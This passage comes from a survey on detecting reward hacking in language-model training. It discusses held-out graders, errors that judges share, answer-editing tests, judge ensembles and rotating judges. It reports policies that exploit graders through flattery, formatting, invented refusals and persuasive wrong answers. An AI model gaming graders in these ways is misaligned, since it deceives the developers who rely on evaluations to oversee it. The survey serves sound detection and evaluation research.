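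Small samples are a more ordinary problem. Raychev and colleagues asked a judge from outside their main experiment to compare stories by policies trained in two different ways. One kind of policy won 42 of 80 comparisons. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate was 42 to 63 per cent, and the judge saw each pair in only one order. If the true rate were 52.5 per cent, an interval of this kind would typically need about 1,500 comparisons to exclude 50 per cent. More comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs. Llama's refusals of former capitals varied widely even between runs with similar graders, so a convincing cross needs several policies per grader.

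### Choosing the held-out grader

A held-out grader is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the training grader. A developer can measure this by giving both graders a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the training grader accepts 20 per cent of the wrong answers and a candidate held-out grader accepts 15 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 3 per cent of the wrong answers. If the real figure is 12 per cent, the candidate would catch only 8 of every 20 wrong answers that the training grader accepts, and the developer should probably look for another one.

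This measurement goes out of date as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share of wrong answers one judge rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models writing them became stronger. Repeating the count on answers from late in training makes sense, even if that means labelling a few hundred by hand.

Without an answer key, one can at least measure how much graders disagree. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) had three reward models rank the same ten answers to each prompt. In its main experiments, a reward model guided a language model's choice of words without any training, and a different reward model sometimes scored the result. The paper attributes a smaller gain under the second reward model to a mismatch in preferences. Two graders trained on different people's preferences can disagree without either being wrong, so a lower score under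 a new grader can reflect ordinary differences in taste as well as fitted quirks.

Judges that learnt from one another, or from a common teacher, are poor checks on each other. GPT-OSS-120B missed the invented refusals when the training judge had learnt from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. When the training judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues saw rewards rise quickly without a matching rise in GPT-OSS-120B's marks, a gap that a developer would have noticed.

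Using a grader from another company helps reduce family preference, a grader's bias toward models from its own family, which can be large enough to change which model wins. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants anticipate needs that users haven't stated, ranked GPT-5.5 first when GPT-5.4 was the judge. On a sample of 50 dialogues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, and both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. Nobody had trained the ranked models against these judges, so such a preference is not evidence of fitting. Family preference is also the reason to start both policies in a cross from the same model, so that any preference a grader has for that model's style applies to both and cancels.

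The test needs to vary the rubric separately from the grader model. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric, their panel's verdict on a medical policy reversed, which changing the grader model alone would not have revealed. If a gain persists when a new grader model uses the old rubric but disappears when the old grader model uses a new rubric, the problem is probably in the rubric's criteria.

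### Why a small gap is weak evidence

Suppose a policy gains 3.0 points under its training grader and 2.9 under a well-chosen held-out grader. In the decomposition used earlier, subtracting one gain from the other cancels both quality and any flaw the graders share. The remaining 0.1 shows that the training grader's quirk contributed little, but the 2.9 could be all quality, all shared flaw, or any mixture of the two.

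Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that adding more graders doesn't reveal an error they all share. If an answer were better by some amount *h*, and every grader's error on it were lower by the same *h*, its scores would not change. Choosing between these two accounts of the answer's quality therefore takes information from outside the graders.

Their analysis also shows how misleading agreement can be. Let *c* be the error that all *J* judges share on an answer and *u* the error that is each judge's own, with every *u* independent and equally variable. Then

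variance of the panel's average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. For four judges with no shared error and Var(*u*) = 4, disagreement is 3 and the panel's average has an error variance of 1. If instead Var(*c*) = 4 and Var(*u*) = 1, disagreement falls to 0.75 while the error variance rises to 4.25. The judges in the second panel agree much more and are much less accurate.

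A larger Qwen judge confirmed nearly all of the apparent improvement in Zhou's mathematics policy, but the answer key showed that the improvement was false.

When a stronger judge serves as the outside reference, its own random errors look exactly like an error that all the other judges share, because the calculation subtracts the same faulty number from each of their scores. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a judge, would avoid this problem, but finding such a pair is harder. On school arithmetic, two reference judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders. A method for certifying how misleading a panel's scores could be also failed to give a useful limit on real data, where Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of answers and estimate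 that they needed about 100,000.

For open-ended work, this leaves human raters, who have their own weaknesses, as GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings showed. They are most useful when they compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them and have time to check the claims.

### Editing the answers and scoring them again

A cheaper test keeps the training grader and changes the answers. The developer makes the same edits to the starting model's answers and the trained policy's, and the grader scores both again. Some obvious edits are stripping out headers and bold type, cutting answers back to their length before training, and deleting any sentence that praises the answer or addresses the grader. The result to report is

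share of gain lost = (gain before editing − gain after editing) / gain before editing

Suppose the grader originally gives the starting model 5.0 and the policy 8.0, a gain of 3.0. After both models' answers are edited, it gives them 4.8 and 6.6. The gain is now 1.8, so 40 per cent of the original gain depended on whatever the edits removed. Editing only the policy's answers would have overstated the loss as 1.4 points instead of 1.2, because editing also lowers the starting model's score by 0.2.

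*Checking the Checkers* cites a result for a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. After a policy was trained against one with GRPO, rephrasing the policy's solutions removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward. The figure measures dependence on wording only if the rephrased solutions were as good as the originals.

The main weakness of this method is that form and quality overlap. A list of doses is easier to follow than the same doses in a paragraph, and shortening medical advice may delete an important warning, so a grader could be right to mark the edited version down. One safeguard is to check the edited answers against the answer key, or have human raters judge them, and discard edits that lower true quality. Another is to do the reverse and add the suspected feature to the starting model's answers, as Su did with headers and bullet points. If the marks rise and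 the accuracy doesn't, the grader's preference for that feature is probably a quirk.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma developed this idea into "evaluator stress tests" in 2026. Afrin and Shihab describe the tests as making controlled changes to outputs in order to separate gains that depend on exploitable features from gains in content. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports detection rates for a different technique. It ran six anomaly detectors on agents that played games, controlled simulated robots or moved around grids. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. They judged that 78.4 per cent of the episodes the detectors flagged contained reward hacking, and the detectors found 81.7 per cent of all such episodes.

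Those rates don't measure how well editing a language model's answers works. At least two of the six detectors compare the reward with a measure of the true objective, which a developer without an answer key doesn't have. The researchers also chose some detection thresholds on the same labelled episodes, although they used cross-validation to limit the advantage this gave them.

Editing the form of an answer won't expose errors of content, such as the wrong sums that Wang's judges accepted. Changing the grading prompt can work better for these errors, as it did when Zhou made the judge solve each problem first, but it did not help Liu and colleagues against the invented refusals. A new prompt can therefore reveal a problem if the score collapses, but a steady score is little proof that there isn't one.

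### Training on several judges

If a policy fits the errors of one judge, one remedy is to train it on several. Afrin and Shihab trace this idea through two studies that first appeared in 2023. Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining reward models reduced the damage from optimising too hard. The combination can use the average score, the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning as reward models, although every member still overrated some bad responses.

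Later work supports both the benefit and the limit. Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 arithmetic problems, then tested all 31 panels that five judges can form. The full panel chose a correct answer for about 10 per cent of the 120 test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge. It much more clearly reduced the overstatement in the winning answer's score. None of the five alternatives to a plain average did clearly better, including CARE, which is designed to allow for errors that judges share. The model's answers were correct only 3 per cent of the time, which limited how much any panel could help, and the study did not train a model on the panel's scores.

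*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy using the average confidence of four models that a solution was correct as the reward. One was the policy itself, and the others were frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy on school arithmetic improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Something similar happened to Zhou's unanimous panel. Yue and Vance's five-judge vote failed for a related reason, since its members doubted the same right answers.

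Averaging judges' scores reduces the effect of a quirk that only one judge has, but not of a flaw they share, so the shared flaw becomes a larger part of what the policy can exploit. Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers have reduced this compute by giving one model several scoring heads, or by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Both methods seem likely to make the members' errors more alike.

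### Changing the judge during training

Rotating graders has much the same effect as averaging them. If grader A gives a bonus of 0.5 for flattery and grader B gives none, alternating between them still rewards flattery with an average bonus of 0.25. In CHERRL, a smaller bonus delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Rotation should work best when the graders have opposite biases, as with the length preferences that Fein and colleagues measured.

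Even a perfect substitute grader has to be used often. In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker rewarded.

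Another approach updates the grader as the policy changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trained policies this way and evaluated them with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then again with GPT-4.1. Under GPT-4.1, these policies still beat those trained with a fixed 235-billion-parameter rubric grader on all four writing and chat benchmarks, by 3.4 to 13.0 points. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on quirks in DeepSeek's grading. But the two judges could share a flaw, and Liu and colleagues' refusing policy had also fooled GPT-4.1.

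Rotating or ensembling judges also leaves fewer of them for testing, because a judge that has contributed to the reward is no longer held out. A developer with four good judges might do better to train on two and keep the other two for testing.

### What each test can find

| Test | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed training | Quirks specific to either grader | Flaws both graders share | At least one extra training run |
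| Held-out panel, including the exploitation rate | Credit that other graders would refuse | Shared flaws and bad criteria | Repeated grading by strong models |
| Same grader, different rubric | Bad or missing criteria | Errors the grader makes under any rubric | Writing new criteria and regrading |
| Answer key, as in the hidden-anchor audit | False gains from any source | Bad reasoning behind right answers | Correct labels |
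| Editing answers | Rewards for form and self-praise | Persuasive errors of content | Rewriting, regrading and checking the edits |
| Log-reading agent | Patterns that spread during training | Habits present from the start | Many model calls, with an unknown rate of false alarms |
| Self-internalisation gap | The point where progress on a rubric stalls | Bad criteria | Little computation and no second grader |
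| Contrastive beliefs | Behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader | Habits that need no such belief | Fine-tuning many pairs of copies |
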